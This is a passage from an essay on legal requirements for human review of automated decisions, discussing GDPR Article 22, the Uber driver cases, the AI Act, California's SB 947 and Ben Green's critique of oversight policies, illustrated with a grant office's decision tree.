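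These cases are good evidence of what organisations owe people and how regulators enforce it, although the appeal could change the result of the larger case. They do not show how many of the drivers were innocent, or whether human reviewers would have identified them. If Uber's staff had read every file carefully but still confirmed every mistaken suspension, the company might well have complied with Article 22 without helping the innocent drivers. None of the four provisions on human review requires an organisation to measure how often its reviewers are right.

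The EU may also relax Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn it from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land reports that an organisation could then fully automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

### Rules that people wrote themselves

These laws may not all cover the grant office's tree. If officials wrote its questions and set the income ceiling, the result might not count as a "decision" under the ICO's draft guidance. The guidance says that a decision needs some evaluation or analysis of personal information, and that a system that only applies a rule a person has already set may not be making one. Its example is a shop that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. The grant tree also applies fixed rules, but applying them involves assessing an applicant's income, family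 and work, and the guidance elsewhere lists the refusal of a benefit as a decision with legal effect.

An applicant whose income is recorded incorrectly needs a review just as much whether an official or a computer chose the income ceiling. The EU's data protection supervisor counts rules with human-chosen limits as automated decision-making. PPC Land likewise argues that the GDPR analysis depends on the consequence for the person, not on whether the system is called artificial intelligence.

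Whether the AI Act and SB 947 apply does depend on the technology. The AI Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules people have defined. Under California's SB 947, an automated decision system must derive from machine learning, statistics, data analysis or artificial intelligence. A tree that CART learned from past applications would probably meet both definitions, while an identical tree that officials drafted in a meeting would probably meet neither. This gives organisations a small incentive to write their rules by hand. The resulting policies might be easier to read, but people would lose some protection against mistakes in them.

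### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Such policies rely on people to recognise when the algorithm is wrong and correct it. Green argues that people mostly cannot do this, and that training and explanations have not solved the problem.

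If he is right, legally requiring oversight does little to improve a bad algorithm but makes it easier to defend. A city that wants to use an unreliable score for benefits can tell critics that an official always has the last word. When the score harms someone, the city and its supplier can blame the official for not catching the error. Without the official, they might have had to show that the score was good enough to use.

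Green would therefore require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for the decision in question and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The grant office could begin by testing its officials on 300 past applications for which a panel had established the correct decisions, showing them the tree's result for each. The test would take about 100 hours. If fewer than half of the officials' overrides were right, the office could not claim that their supervision made the tree more accurate.

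The evidence from bail and probation supports Green's main premise, but the evidence from child protection is more favourable to people. This is a reason to test each arrangement separately, as he proposes, rather than assume that oversight always fails. But his plan can also delay the use of a system that makes fewer errors. If officials working without the tree make 200 errors in 1,000 cases a year, and the tree would make 135, each year of testing and public review means 65 avoidable errors. A short trial would be worth those extra errors for a new and doubtful system, but perhaps not for every small change to an old one.

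### What a power to reverse protects

One can accept Green's evidence and still want somebody to have the power to reverse a decision. Suppose 60 people ask the grant office to review their refusals, and the reviewer reverses 20, 10 rightly and 10 wrongly. The accuracy of the office's decisions has not changed, but 10 households that were entitled to the money now have it, and they might have had no other way to get it. The 10 mistaken payments do less harm than 10 wrongful refusals would have.

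A reviewer's power to change a decision matters most when the person affected can prove that the decision is wrong. If Uber's software suspends a driver for taking a long detour, and he has a photograph showing that the road was closed, he needs someone who will look at the photograph and has the authority to restore his account. That reviewer doesn't have to predict fraud better than the software does on average. Correcting this one mistake would barely change an average over thousands of drivers, but it could be worth weeks of income to him.

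This reply is much stronger for reviews that people request than for routine supervision. In most of the experiments and court records behind Green's argument, people had to notice errors that nobody had pointed out. Someone who asks for a review supplies a reason to doubt the decision and often new evidence. Even Australia's aged care department, whose reviewers probably could not choose a different funding level, changed many of the decisions people challenged. The overseers in Article 14 and the reviewers in SB 947 usually start without such help, so Green's demand for evidence applies more strongly to them.

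A right to review also does not justify using a poor policy. The office should still fix leaf C or refer its cases, because many of the people the tree wrongly refuses there would never complain. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. If the same were true of the 25 people the tree wrongly refuses at leaf A, about ten would not know they could ask for it. The office could reach more of them by printing the path in the refusal letter, with a box beside each answer for the applicant to tick if it is wrong.
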